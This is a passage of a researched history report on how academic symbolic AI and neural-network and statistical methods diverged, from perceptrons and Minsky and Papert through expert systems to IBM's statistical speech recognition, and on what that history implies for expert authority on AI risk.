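# Academic AI and deep learning: how the textbooks and the breakthroughs came apart, and what that means for expertise on AI risk

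## What the divide is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do things that people need intelligence to do, such as following a conversation, recognising a face or proving a theorem. Since the 1950s, researchers have taken two main approaches. In symbolic AI, people choose the symbols, write down the rules and facts, and program a computer to reason or search with them. In statistical AI, people collect data and have a computer estimate probabilities or make predictions from it. Neural networks, programs made of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers, belong to statistical AI in this broad sense. Nearly all the AI systems now in the news are neural networks.

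*Between the Booms*, a history column by Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, says that the approaches that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics or probability. By the time AI became a regular part of computer science degrees in the 1980s, textbooks no longer covered neural networks at all. In this report, "the academic AI tradition" means the ideas in the general textbooks and courses, which also prevailed at general conferences such as the meeting of the AAAI (the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence). The term refers to those ideas rather than to everyone with a university job, and some of the people whose work overtook the tradition were professors.

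### Is "flies" a verb?

Part-of-speech tagging is a small task that illustrates the difference between the methods. It means labeling each word in a text as a noun, a verb or another part of speech, such as deciding whether "flies" is a noun or a verb in "Time flies like an arrow." Tagging used to be a standard early step in getting a computer to handle language.

People find "Time flies like an arrow" trivial to understand, but a computer might not, because most of its words can be more than one part of speech. *Experiments with a Powerful Parser* (Kay, 1967) lists "time" as a noun, a verb or an adjective; "flies" as a plural noun or a verb; "like" as a noun, a preposition or a verb; "an" only as an article; and "arrow" as a noun or an adjective. These options allow 36 ways of labelling the five words (Kay's paper gives 30, which looks like a slip), and an English speaker notices only one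 of them.

In the symbolic approach, a programmer writes rules. *Part-of-Speech Tagging*, a set of Edinburgh lecture slides (Cohen, 2018), gives a typical one: if the previous word is a determiner, such as "the", cross out the verb options. This correctly makes "can" a noun in "the can". It doesn't help with "flies" in "time flies", because "time" is not a determiner, so the programmer adds a rule to prefer a verb after a noun. The new rule gets "time flies" right but fails on "Fruit flies like a banana", a companion sentence credited to the linguist Anthony Oettinger. The programmer could add that fruit flies exist and time flies don't, but that is a fact about the world rather than a rule of grammar, and it is hard to see where the list of such facts would end.

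AI researchers of the 1970s accepted this and began coding the facts. In *Time flies like an arrow*, Wilks (1977) described his program, which used rules of thumb about the world, such as that living things may fall when something hits them. With this rule, a computer can work out who fell in "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall". Wilks acknowledged that the method might not work on the sentence in his title. A program that knew that birds and planes fly, and that a person can time a fly, might well read the sentence as an order to time some flies.

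*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), traces systems of hand-written rules from one with 14 rules in 1958–59 to one with 500 in 1963. A 1971 successor, TAGGIT, correctly labelled 77% of a million-word collection of English, and people labelled the rest by hand.

Counting gets rid of most of the rule-writing. It starts from a large body of text in which people have already labelled every word, and the computer counts two things: how often one label follows another, and how often a label goes with a particular word. In the newspaper text that Jurafsky and Martin use, modal verbs (words like "will" and "can") occur 13,124 times, and a verb in its base form comes next 10,471 times, which gives a probability of 0.80. "Will" itself accounts for 4,046 of those modals, or 0.31. To label a new sentence, the program looks for the sequence of labels with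 the largest product of such numbers:

$$\hat t_{1:n}=\arg\max_{t_1\ldots t_n}\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i\mid t_i)\,P(t_i\mid t_{i-1})$$

Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th word and $t_i$ its label. Suppose that a noun follows a noun with probability 0.4 and a verb follows a noun with probability 0.6 (toy figures from Cohen). Suppose also that "flies" makes up one in 10,000 nouns and two in 10,000 verbs (invented figures). If "time" is a noun, then the score for "flies" as a noun is 0.4 × 0.0001 = 0.00004, and as a verb 0.6 × 0.0002 = 0.00012. The verb score is three times as high, so the method labels "flies" a verb without needing any facts about insects.

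The program has to multiply along the whole sentence because a choice that looks best at one word can turn out badly at the next. In Cohen's example, the headline "deal talks fail", "talks" scores higher after two words as a verb (0.0288) than as a noun (0.0128), but the best labelling of the full headline makes it a noun.

In this simple form of counting, the word "time" affects the score of "flies" only through its label, and "fruit" has the same label. So the program must rank the two readings in the same order for both of Oettinger's sentences, and it will get one of them wrong. Counting pairs of actual words would help, given enough text that mentions fruit flies.

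In 1994 Schmid, in *Part-of-Speech Tagging with Neural Networks*, gave the same job to a network. To label a word, the network takes in that word, the three before it and the two after. Each of these six words is represented by 48 numbers, which show how likely each possible label is. For the current and following words, these numbers are probabilities calculated from counts, so the network did not have to learn everything from scratch. The network has 48 output units, one per label. Each input is connected to each output unit by a weight, a number that multiplies the input, which makes 6 × 48 × 48 = 13,824 weights. Each output unit adds up its weighted inputs plus a constant and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1, and the network picks the label with the highest output.

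No person picks those weights. Training sets them, which means running the network on examples with known answers and adjusting the weights to shrink the error. For each word Schmid's target was 1 for the correct label's unit and 0 for all the others. The basic adjustment to the weight between input $i$ and output $j$ is

$$\Delta w_{ij}=\eta\,a_i\,\delta_j,\qquad \delta_j=a_j(1-a_j)(t_j-a_j)$$

where $a_i$ is the input, $a_j$ the output, $t_j$ the target, and $\eta$ a small number that controls the size of the steps. Say the noun unit for "flies" comes out at 0.6 when it should be 0. Then $\delta_j$ is 0.6 × 0.4 × (−0.6) = −0.144. With $\eta$ at 0.1, a weight carrying an input of 0.9 goes down by about 0.013. Schmid's computer did this kind of thing for four million cycles, which took a day. When a network has further layers of units between input and output, a procedure called backpropagation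 works out how each of the earlier weights should change too.

Schmid trained the network on two million words and tested it on 100,000 others. It labeled 96.22% of them correctly. A tagger that counted runs of three labels got 96.06%, and one that used a hidden Markov model, the kind of model used in the calculation above, got 94.24%. Adding a middle layer of 50 units made the network slightly worse.

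Neural networks have no decisive advantage on this task. Thirty years later, Jurafsky and Martin put both counting and neural methods at about 97% on English, roughly the same as human labellers, and giving each word its most common label already scores 92%. The task is useful for showing where each method stores its knowledge. A linguist can read a rule and argue with it, or look up a count and see which sentences it came from, but Schmid's 13,824 weights contain no statement about "flies" that a linguist could dispute.

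### Deep learning and benchmarks

Connectionism is the older name for the attempt to get intelligence out of neural networks. Deep learning, its modern form, trains networks with many layers, usually with large amounts of data and computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image network whose first layers may learn to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. The network learns these features during training rather than having programmers specify them.

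In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers spend this much partly because of scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's prediction error, its size, and the amount of data and computing power used to train it.

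Schmid's 100,000 test words served as a small benchmark, a fixed test with a score that lets people compare systems. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls the method "one simple trick": split the data in two, let builders do whatever they like with the training part, and rank their models on the rest. Benchmarks can become less useful as methods improve. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits once used to test new techniques, current methods score about 99.87%, and researchers regard it as solved. Benchmarks can also mislead, because long competition on one test may produce models that do well on little else. Even so, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), machine learning researchers now judge a new method largely by whether it beats the best existing score.

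### Three divides

People who complain that "academics" missed deep learning tend to treat three disagreements as one: a disagreement about methods, one about working habits, and one between kinds of employer.

The disagreement over methods is between symbolic and statistical AI, and it was most bitter between symbolic researchers and connectionists. In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) mapped the 100 authors most cited in papers that mention artificial intelligence, linking authors who were cited together in the same papers. The map showed two clusters, one containing the founders of symbolic AI and the other the neural network researchers.

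Researchers also differ in their working habits. Some want a theory of why a method should work before they trust it, while others build something, measure it, and keep whatever scores best. The two habits clashed at a computer vision conference in October 2012, which one researcher described to Cardon and colleagues. The leading entries in an image recognition contest had been within a percentage point of each other, at about 27% error. Then a team under Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto presented a large neural network with an error of 17% (figures from the researcher's memory). The researcher said the people it upset "weren't exactly formal logic people" but thought you had to be able to explain each step.

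The divide between symbolic and statistical AI does not match the divide between putting theory first and just measuring results. In the 1980s Judea Pearl of the University of California rebuilt much of AI on probability, but in his models human experts define how things relate, so that a program can point to the chain of reasons behind a conclusion. Pearl has dismissed current methods as "just fitting a curve to data". SYSTRAN, a commercial translation program, was built on dictionaries and hand-written rules, yet its makers ignored both linguists and AI theorists and preferred demonstrations. Wilks reported that at one in Zurich in June 1975, it translated 30,000 words of previously unseen Russian text.

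Habits may explain more of the later history than methods do. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) used interviews and computational analyses to argue that benchmarking prepared the field for deep learning. They think the focus on ever-larger models brought remarkable achievements but also held back progress on explainability, ethical harms and energy use.

You can infer very little about which methods a researcher believed in from whether they worked at a university or a company. The history doesn't fit the usual story, in which professors clung to logic while companies got on with what worked. Neural networks were a marginal subject until the 2010s, and much of the work that kept them going came from universities, including Hinton's group in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal and Yann LeCun's at New York University. IBM pioneered statistical work on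 language from the 1970s, and nobody inside the company thought of it as AI. Symbolic AI also had its great boom in companies, when start-ups sold rule-based "expert systems" in the 1980s.

### The question about authority

This history matters mainly because the same people are now giving opinions on AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and lasting loss of control. Most listeners cannot judge the arguments themselves, so they have to rely on deference, adjusting their beliefs because an expert holds a view. If a field's official teaching missed what later worked, how far should listeners trust its members on where the technology leads?

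The forum post *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* asks whether the intuitions of people who succeeded at building neural networks should carry over to predicting what superintelligent machines would do. The subtitle of *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* answers sceptically that these technologists have proved doubters wrong before, "but the past doesn't predict the future".

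Discounting academic AI researchers' views on risk because of their tradition's record rests on two assumptions, and either could be false. The first is that a particular researcher shared the tradition's mistake about which methods would work. Being a professor doesn't establish this, since Hinton was a professor and spent his career working on neural networks. The second is that being wrong about which methods would work makes someone a worse judge of how those methods will affect the world. Researchers who were right about the methods still disagree about the risk. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now warn of catastrophe, while LeCun does not believe that AI could pose an existential risk.

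## 1957 to 1990: how neural networks dropped out of AI and its textbooks

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, began work in 1957 on the perceptron, a neural network that he hoped would learn to recognise things much as a brain does. The US Navy funded the work. The perceptron first ran as a simulation on an IBM computer, and by 1960 Rosenblatt's group had built it as a room-sized machine, the Mark I. Newspapers covered it widely. Twenty years later, when universities were teaching AI to large numbers of students, the leading textbooks left out this line of work.

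### The Mark I Perceptron

The Mark I had a camera with a 20 × 20 grid of light sensors where the film would normally go. According to Hay, Lynch and Smith's *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (1960), wires ran from the 400 sensors to 512 "association units" in an effectively random pattern. An association unit added up the signals reaching it, some of which counted as negative, and switched on if the total passed a threshold. The association units fed eight response units, which also switched on or off, and the pattern of response lights was the machine's answer.

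Only the last set of connections could learn. Each association unit had a knob that set its output voltage, from −11 to +11 volts, and a small electric motor that turned the knob. The positions of these 512 knobs were the machine's weights and its entire memory. At full power, a motor turned its knob at about a sixteenth of a revolution per minute. Erasing the memory for a new experiment took about 20 minutes, until the motors stopped.

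To train the machine, an operator showed it a picture, read the response lights, and flipped a switch for each light that was wrong. This sent current to the motors of the association units that had contributed to the mistake. The operator checked the answer every few seconds until it was correct, then moved on to the next picture.

Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, a thesis based partly on interviews with the people involved, writes the learning rule as

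$$\Delta w_{ji}=\eta\,(t_j-o_j)\,v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if association unit $i$ is on and 0 if it is off, $o_j$ is the output of response unit $j$, $t_j$ is the output it should have had, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If the answer is right, $t_j-o_j$ is zero and nothing changes. If the response unit stayed off when it should have come on, every active connection gets a little stronger. If it came on when it should have stayed off, they get a little weaker.

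Suppose that four association units feed one response unit, with weights of 0.3, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.1, and that the response unit comes on if its total is at least zero. A picture switches on the first, third and fourth association units. The total is 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.2, so the response unit stays off. If it should have come on, and $\eta$ is 0.1, the three active weights rise to 0.4, −0.5 and 0.2. The second weight stays at 0.8 because its unit was off. When the same picture is shown again, the total is 0.1 and the response unit comes on. Schmid's part-of-speech tagger of 1994 used nearly the same rule.

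A correction for one picture can spoil the answer for another, so it isn't obvious that this process ever finishes. Rosenblatt proved in 1960 that it does, provided that some setting of the weights gets every picture right. Liu (2023), in *Reading Perceptrons*, gives a short version of the proof. Treat each picture as a list of numbers $x$, and flip the signs for pictures that should leave the unit off, so that a good list of weights gives a positive total every time. Suppose a list of weights $w^*$ of length 1 gives a total of at least $\gamma$ on every picture, and no picture is longer than $R$. Start with all weights at zero and add $x$ to the weights $w$ after each mistake. Each correction raises $w\cdot w^*$ by at least $\gamma$, so after $n$ corrections it is at least $n\gamma$. But a mistake means that $w\cdot x$ was zero or negative, so each correction adds at most $R^2$ to the squared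 length of $w$. Therefore

$$n\gamma\;\le\;w\cdot w^*\;\le\;\lVert w\rVert\;\le\;R\sqrt n,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\le (R/\gamma)^2$$

With $R$ at 5 and $\gamma$ at 0.5, for example, the machine can make at most 100 mistakes before it gets everything right.

This was a real result, and it drew other researchers into the field, but the publicity went well beyond it. In a magazine article, Rosenblatt (1958) announced a machine that would recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". At a press event in Washington that July, the Navy presented what the New York Times called the embryo of a computer that it expected to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In the demonstration, the simulated perceptron only had to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of its field, and it got 97 out of 100 right. Olazaran points out that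 its answers depended on which sensors the squares covered, not on their shape. It could not have told triangles from squares of similar size if both had been placed in random positions. *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation* (Murray, 1961), from the same laboratory, claimed only that people could teach the Mark I to recognise simple graphic forms.

### Exclusive-or

Rosenblatt's theorem applies only if a solution exists, and for some very simple problems none does. The usual example is "exclusive-or", where the output should be on if exactly one of two inputs is on, and off otherwise.

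Connect the two inputs directly to one output unit, with weights $a$ and $b$ and a threshold $\theta$. The unit comes on when its total is at least $\theta$. Exclusive-or then makes four demands:

- Neither input on, output off: $0<\theta$
- First input on, output on: $a\ge\theta$
- Second input on, output on: $b\ge\theta$
- Both inputs on, output off: $a+b<\theta$

Adding the two middle lines gives $a+b\ge 2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is positive, $a+b$ must be more than $\theta$, which contradicts the last line. So no weights will work, and training would never end.

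Exclusive-or is one of many functions that a unit of this kind cannot compute. Such a unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible on-off functions of two inputs, but only 104 of the 256 functions of three inputs and 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four.

Adding a unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This unit gives each input a weight of 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it comes on only when both inputs are on, and it then sends −2 to the output unit. The output unit also receives each input directly with a weight of 1, and has a threshold of 1. If only one input is on, the output unit's total is 1, so it comes on. If both are on, its total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it stays off.

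The Mark I perceptron could solve exclusive-or if operators wired it to. IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* (2026), a popular account from the Indian Institute of Science, says it never could, which is wrong if taken literally. The machine had a layer of association units between its sensors and its response units, and operators could use a plugboard to connect the sensors to that layer however they liked. They could wire one association unit so that sensor A counted for it and sensor B against it, and a second unit the other way round. The first would come on only when A alone was lit and the second only when B alone was lit, so the response unit would only have to add them up. But the Mark I couldn't learn these connections. Either a person had to work out which ones a problem needed, or the random wiring had to include them by luck.

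### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky had known Rosenblatt since they were classmates at the Bronx High School of Science, and had tried neural networks before turning to symbolic AI. The two argued at conferences in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and colleagues remembered watching the quarrels as entertainment. Rosenblatt (1961) recommended a critical article by Minsky as an "entertaining statement of the views of the loyal opposition". From about 1963 Minsky worked with Seymour Papert, a mathematician newly arrived at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), on a full theory of what perceptrons could not do. They published it in 1969 as *Perceptrons*.

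Minsky and Papert's motives were partly about research funding. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers were seeking money for bigger machines even though the existing ones "didn't seem to be going anywhere". Papert later admitted to "some hostility in the energy behind the research".

The mathematics is still mostly sound, and it covers much more than exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert allowed for a middle layer like the Mark I's and asked how many points of the picture each unit in it would need to be connected to. They called the largest such number the order of the perceptron. If a task needs only a low order, many units can do it together, each connected to a few points. If the order has to grow with the picture, combining small local pieces of evidence no longer works.

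Their cleanest result is about parity, or whether the number of lit points is odd. (Exclusive-or is parity for two points.) They proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one unit takes in every point of the picture. Shuffling the points doesn't change how many are lit, so averaging a perceptron that computes parity over all possible shuffles gives another that also computes it. In the new perceptron, a unit's weight depends only on how many points it takes in. The total reaching the output is then a polynomial in the number of lit points, and its degree is at most the largest number of points any unit takes in. But the output has to flip each time another point lights up. On a picture of 400 points it flips 400 times, which requires a polynomial of degree at least 400. So some unit must take in all 400 points, while an association unit in the Mark I could take at most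 40 connections.

Liu infers from Minsky and Papert's results that a perceptron whose weights start at zero needs at least $2^n/n$ steps to learn parity on $n$ points. That is at least 52,000 steps for 20 points and 27 billion for 40. A machine that can tell whether a figure is all in one piece would probably be more useful than one that computes parity. Minsky and Papert proved that the order for this task must grow at least as fast as the cube root of the number of points. They also showed that a small step-by-step program could do the task by moving around the picture and remembering just two locations. This understandably made symbolic programs look like the better investment.

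The book's theory of learning covers only machines in which everything but the final weights stays fixed, so it didn't settle what would happen if the earlier layers could learn too. Minsky and Papert noted that if each layer of a machine has a cap on its order, then so does the whole machine. This is true but not very restrictive, since with ten inputs to a unit, two layers can cover 100 points and three can cover 1,000. They thought that layered machines without any cap could compute so much that there was little of interest to prove about them. They expected the extension to several layers to be "sterile", but they called this an "intuitive judgment" and said that explaining or rejecting it was an important research problem.

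The book reports no experiments. In one of its closing sections, an imagined reader asks about simply trying a perceptron on the connectedness problem, and the answer is "No." This is a very clear example of the habit of wanting a theory first. The habit worked very well for the machines covered by the book's theorems, but offered little guidance about other machines.

### Did the book kill the field?

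According to IISc Connect, the critique set off the first "AI winter", a long slump in funding and interest. The Open University is more cautious, writing in its course material that the book is "often credited" with ending the perceptron's generous funding. Minsky joked in 1994 that the book had the same role as the Necronomicon, a fictional book of forbidden magic that people often cite but never read.

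The dates don't fit the story well. In 1961, eight years before the book came out, J. K. Hawkins published a review in a leading engineering journal that used exclusive-or to explain the limits of single-layer networks. Hawkins also wrote that extra layers would remove the limits, but that nobody had found a general way to train them. Rosenblatt's own book listed fifteen unsolved problems, including training the earlier layers and separating a figure from its background, which Rosenblatt called one of the two most baffling.

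Two of the other main groups had stopped work on neural networks by about 1966. One was at Stanford University, where in 1960 Bernard Widrow and a student, Marcian Hoff, had found a learning rule much like Rosenblatt's. Their method for two-layer networks was to change whichever first-layer units would fix the error with the fewest adjustments. It worked on a network of four units, but they never found a general rule for larger networks. Widrow told Olazaran that the group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", and that this was the main reason it stopped.

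The other group was at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which had built a network machine called Minos. Charles Rosen, who worked on it, recalled that the most critical problem was how to train more than one layer, and that everybody knew about it. The group was running out of money and was impressed by symbolic work on vision at MIT, where programs turned photographs of blocks into line drawings and compared them with stored shapes. It hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach it Lisp, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and began building a robot called Shakey.

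Rosenblatt carried on until July 1971, when he died in a sailing accident on his 43rd birthday. It is hard to say how much his death mattered. Perceptrons lost their most determined advocate just as the book's reputation was spreading, but the other large groups had already been out of the field for five years.

So the book's publication can't have caused the collapse. Its arguments may still have contributed, because Minsky had been making them in public since the late 1950s, and the researchers Olazaran interviewed agreed that they had done damage. Rosen said that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". These researchers were on the losing side and were recalling events from some 25 years earlier, but citation data suggest a similar date. Cardon and colleagues found that symbolic papers began to be cited more than connectionist ones in the early 1960s.

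The "first AI winter" is doubtful too. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), another of his history columns, Thomas Haigh argues that it never happened, because AI research as a whole grew steadily through the 1970s and only one branch of it shrank.

Olazaran argues that the simpler story caught on because of how scientific controversies end. In this account, evidence can always support more than one reading, and a controversy ends when one side has gathered enough allies, money and institutions that the other can no longer sustain its reading. The winners' version then looks like plain fact. The official history, in which two mathematicians showed that neural networks were a dead end, grew out of the rise of symbolic AI and helped to justify it. People forgot that the crucial claim about layered networks had been an intuition.

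That last part seems right, and it explains something the mathematics can't. But Olazaran also holds, as a matter of method, that one side's technical superiority is never the cause of its victory, only a result. This is hard to reconcile with the interviews. Widrow left because the networks wouldn't train and the same learning rule was working very well elsewhere, not because of Minsky's allies at MIT. The rule could steer antennas away from interference, and engineers at Bell Laboratories put similar rules into telephone equipment to cancel echoes and clean up signals. Widrow later described the device inside an ordinary modem as a neural network with one neuron.

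### The textbooks

In the 1960s, AI teachers mostly used collections of articles. The first proper textbooks came in the 1970s, and Haigh found seven published between 1971 and 1977. All eight authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford, and three had done their doctorates under Minsky. Four of the eight (Nils Nilsson, Richard Duda, Peter Hart and Raphael) worked at SRI, the laboratory that had just given up on Minos. So the textbook writers had not simply overlooked neural networks. Nilsson had published a study of layered learning machines in 1965, and soon afterwards concluded that the approach had gone about as far as it could for the time being.

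The most widely used of the seven was *Artificial Intelligence* (1977) by Patrick Winston, the director of MIT's AI laboratory. Winston specialised in machine learning and computer vision, which now rely largely on neural networks, but he never mentioned connectionism in the book. Its first serious competitor was Nilsson's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence* (1980). In 1983 Elaine Rich, a recent graduate of Carnegie Mellon University, published a textbook that went through several editions and became the main rival to Winston's. Rich gave neural networks two sentences, saying that there had been many attempts to build learning programs from random networks but that "none of them have met with any degree of success", so the book would not discuss them further.

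Meanwhile AI was moving from the edge of the computer science degree towards the middle. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing, publishes model curricula, and Haigh uses them to follow the change:

| Year | Place of AI in the ACM's model curriculum |
|---|---|
| 1968 | One of 22 courses, an advanced option for master's students and for undergraduates concentrating on theory |
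| 1978 | An elective on knowledge representation, search and system architecture, with Lisp recommended for a core course |
| 1991 | With robotics, one of ten subjects for every student, with nine lecture hours |

Nine hours is not much, though databases got the same. These documents were only recommendations. Haigh thinks middling universities followed them most closely, while universities like MIT and Stanford built courses around their own staff. But middling universities were also less likely to have someone who could teach a different version of the subject. The number of students was also growing fast. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later.

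### Blocks and rules

Students of this period learned two general ideas, search and knowledge representation, and then a lot of examples.

Search means working through possible sequences of actions to find one that reaches a goal. The number of sequences grows quickly with their length. With ten actions available at each step, there are a million sequences of six steps and a trillion of twelve. Researchers at MIT in the 1970s dealt with this by having their programs work in small, simplified worlds. The most famous result was SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote for a thesis in 1971. Its world was a simulated table of coloured blocks and pyramids, with a simulated robot arm. A person typed in English, and the program moved blocks and typed replies. Winograd wrote a piece of program for each verb, so that interpreting an instruction and carrying it out were closely linked. SHRDLU could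 handle questions such as whether anything was bigger than every pyramid but narrower than whatever was supporting it. It could also work out what the word "it" referred to and explain what it had just done.

For decades, nearly every AI student read part of the dialogue between Winograd and his program SHRDLU. Winograd later said that the dialogue had been carefully scripted and that the program never worked reliably, even with blocks. Researchers had hoped its methods would extend to ordinary language, but they didn't.

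Researchers in knowledge representation studied how to store facts so that a program could use them. From 1974 Minsky promoted "frames", which describe a type of thing and its usual properties. A frame for birds might list flying as a usual property, and a frame for penguins beneath it would record that penguins don't fly. Rich wrote in her textbook that "one of the few hard and fast results" of AI's first 20 years was that intelligence requires knowledge.

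Expert systems were the commercial version of this idea. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford argued that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed an expert, wrote down candidate rules, and ran them on test cases. When the program got a case wrong, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind the error and asked the expert what needed changing. Feigenbaum's group built Mycin, a system for diagnosing blood infections, in this way. This was a kind of training by correction, like the operator's work at the Mark I's switches, except that people decided what each correction should be and could read the resulting rules.

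The example in almost every textbook was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the computer maker DEC. Customers ordered DEC's VAX computers in many combinations of parts, and XCON turned each order into a complete configuration for the factory. To give an invented example, a rule might add a controller to any order that had a disk drive but nothing to control it. The first version had 480 rules. XCON cut months from delivery times, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

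The method behind XCON worked in a narrow field where experts could explain what they did. The most ambitious attempt to go beyond narrow fields was Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in the 1980s. Lenat wanted to give a computer the everyday knowledge it would need to read an encyclopedia, the same kind of knowledge needed for the fruit flies example in part-of-speech tagging. He estimated that writing it all down by hand would take 2,000 person-years. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules without achieving what Lenat hoped for.

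### The AI winter of the late 1980s

During the boom in expert systems, two start-ups from MIT sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp. Governments also funded AI, partly out of fear of Japan, which had announced a large project to build a new generation of computers. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched a programme and promised Congress that it would produce military applications, including self-driving vehicles.

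At the AAAI's 1984 meeting, Drew McDermott of Yale (no relation to XCON's designer) described a worst case in which, five years later, the vehicles had failed to run, the Japanese project had led nowhere, the start-ups had gone under, and researchers were renaming their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". He said some people called this the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating.

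Much of it came true. DARPA gave up on its land vehicle at the end of 1987, and the market for expert systems collapsed. Companies had bought the software to replace expensive experts, but needed other expensive experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. DEC could easily afford them if its savings were as large as it said, nearly $700,000 for each of those staff, but few other companies had a problem that suited the method so well.

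This winter hit the kind of AI that was in the textbooks, just as the subject was becoming compulsory. In 1988 an ACM task force named AI and robotics one of nine core areas of computer science, and the 1991 curriculum included it for every student. Haigh studied at the University of Manchester in the early 1990s, where the AI teaching was still mostly symbolic methods and expert systems, and came away feeling he had learned "a well-established body of techniques".

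### Was it a reasonable choice?

Universities taught symbolic AI partly for reasons that had little to do with whether it was right. A handful of laboratories produced both the researchers and the textbooks, and other universities taught what was in the textbooks. Symbolic AI was also convenient to teach. A student could follow SHRDLU's reasoning on paper but would have learned little from a list of a neural network's 512 voltages. Lecturers could organise a course around search and knowledge representation, and teach everything else through worked examples. The 1968 curriculum had already called the subject "essentially descriptive" and suggested teaching it as a survey of accomplishments.

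But there was also a good case against neural networks on the merits, at least in the late 1960s. A researcher who chose Lisp over Minos in 1966 was making a sensible bet. The perceptron's best-known demonstration was telling left from right. Several capable groups had tried for years to train more than one layer, and all had failed. The hardware was also far too small. Schmid's small tagger of 1994 had 27 times as many weights as a machine that filled a room. Simulating a network on an ordinary computer removed the need for motors, but computers were slow too, and nobody had a rule for training more than one layer. Backpropagation, which eventually solved that problem, did not come into general use until the second half of the 1980s.

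The textbooks of 1977 and 1983 are harder to defend. Rich left out neural networks on the grounds that they had had no success, but that standard would also have excluded much of the rest of the syllabus. Haigh writes that the books of the period consisted mostly of detailed descriptions of specialised systems, few of which anyone had used outside chosen demonstrations. Networks had also succeeded in telephone systems, which used Widrow and Hoff's learning rule, but engineers there called it adaptive filtering and AI researchers had no reason to notice. A fair account in 1983 would have been that single-layer networks were useful but limited, that nobody knew how to train deeper ones, and that the field's most prominent critics had listed the question as open.

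This omission affects how much weight to give the views of people who learned AI from these books. A typical AI course in the 1980s never mentioned neural networks, so its students had no chance to evaluate them. If a thousand of those students later doubted that networks would amount to much, their doubts were closer to one judgement than to a thousand independent ones. A few dozen people made that judgement in the mid-1960s on the evidence they had then, and later courses and textbooks passed it on without the evidence.

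The few who had studied neural networks closely were not much better at predicting what was coming. Papert had spent years on the theory of perceptrons and knew their limits as well as anyone. In late 1985, he attended a meeting to plan an issue of the journal Daedalus on AI, and he knew then that research on connectionism was growing. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), written for that issue, he recalled that he "would have expressed disbelief" if anybody at the meeting had predicted that the subject would soon burst out of the technical journals.

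## 1972 to 2011: statistics and neural networks return by separate routes

Neural networks regained attention in 1986, within a year of the meeting that Papert remembered. By then, researchers had been bringing statistics back to AI's problems for more than a decade, and most of them had nothing to do with neural networks. Engineers at IBM used word counts to transcribe speech and then to translate French. Judea Pearl, in Los Angeles, showed AI researchers how to reason with probabilities. A loose group that included psychologists and physicists found a practical way to train networks with more than one layer. Academic AI researchers welcomed Pearl's work much more warmly than the rest, though people now tend to group all of it together as the rise of machine learning.

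### Speech recognition at IBM

In 1969 J. R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories called for a stop to all speech recognition research, describing it as an "artful deceit" by "untrustworthy engineers". According to *Between Signal and Symbol* (2019), Pierce thought speech recognition would work only once computers knew a language about as well as a native speaker. DARPA began a six-year speech programme in 1971, under the heading of AI, and most of its teams tried to supply that knowledge with hand-written rules.

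IBM took up speech recognition for a more commercial reason. Frederick Jelinek, who took over its speech group in 1972, recalled in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009) that the company feared its customers would soon have all the computing power they needed, and that somebody suggested speech recognition would use up a lot of it. Jelinek came from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy lines. As a student he had sat in on Noam Chomsky's lectures and wanted to switch to linguistics, but his adviser insisted that he finish his doctorate first.

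Jelinek's group treated the speaker's words as a message and the sound at the microphone as a garbled copy of it. Given the sound $A$, the computer looks for the words $W$ that come out best in

$$\hat W=\arg\max_W P(A\mid W)\,P(W)$$

$P(A\mid W)$ is the probability that a person saying the words $W$ would make the sound $A$. $P(W)$ is the probability of anyone saying those words, which the computer can estimate from written text alone.

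Suppose someone dictates "please write soon". "Write" and "right" sound the same, so $P(A\mid W)$ can't separate them and the choice depends on $P(W)$. Take an invented collection of 100,000 words, in which "please" occurs 200 times and "soon" 50 times:

| | "write" | "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences in total | 100 | 400 |
| Occurrences just after "please" | 8 | 0 |
| Occurrences just before "soon" | 3 | 2 |

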